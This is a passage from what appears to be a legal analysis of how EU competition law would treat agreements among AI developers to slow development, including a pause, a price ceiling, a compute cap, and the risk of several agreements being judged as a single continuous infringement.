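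The results for the pause and the ceiling depend most on how a court interprets the law. If a court applied paragraph 110 strictly and confined the newer guidance to sustainability agreements, the three-month pause would probably fail. If it accepted vigorous price competition as enough, the ceiling could pass. The 90-day hold should pass on either interpretation. The result for the compute cap depends more on technical evidence, especially on whether better algorithms can keep the developers' models improving at different rates.

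Splitting one slowdown into several agreements would not guarantee developers that each is assessed separately. Hua and Belfield explain that an authority may treat related agreements as a "single and continuous infringement". The authority must show that the agreements belong to an overall plan with a common aim, that each company meant to contribute, and that each knew of the others' conduct or could have foreseen it and accepted the risk. Four leaders that signed a three-month pause in January and another in April could therefore have to defend them as a single six-month pause.
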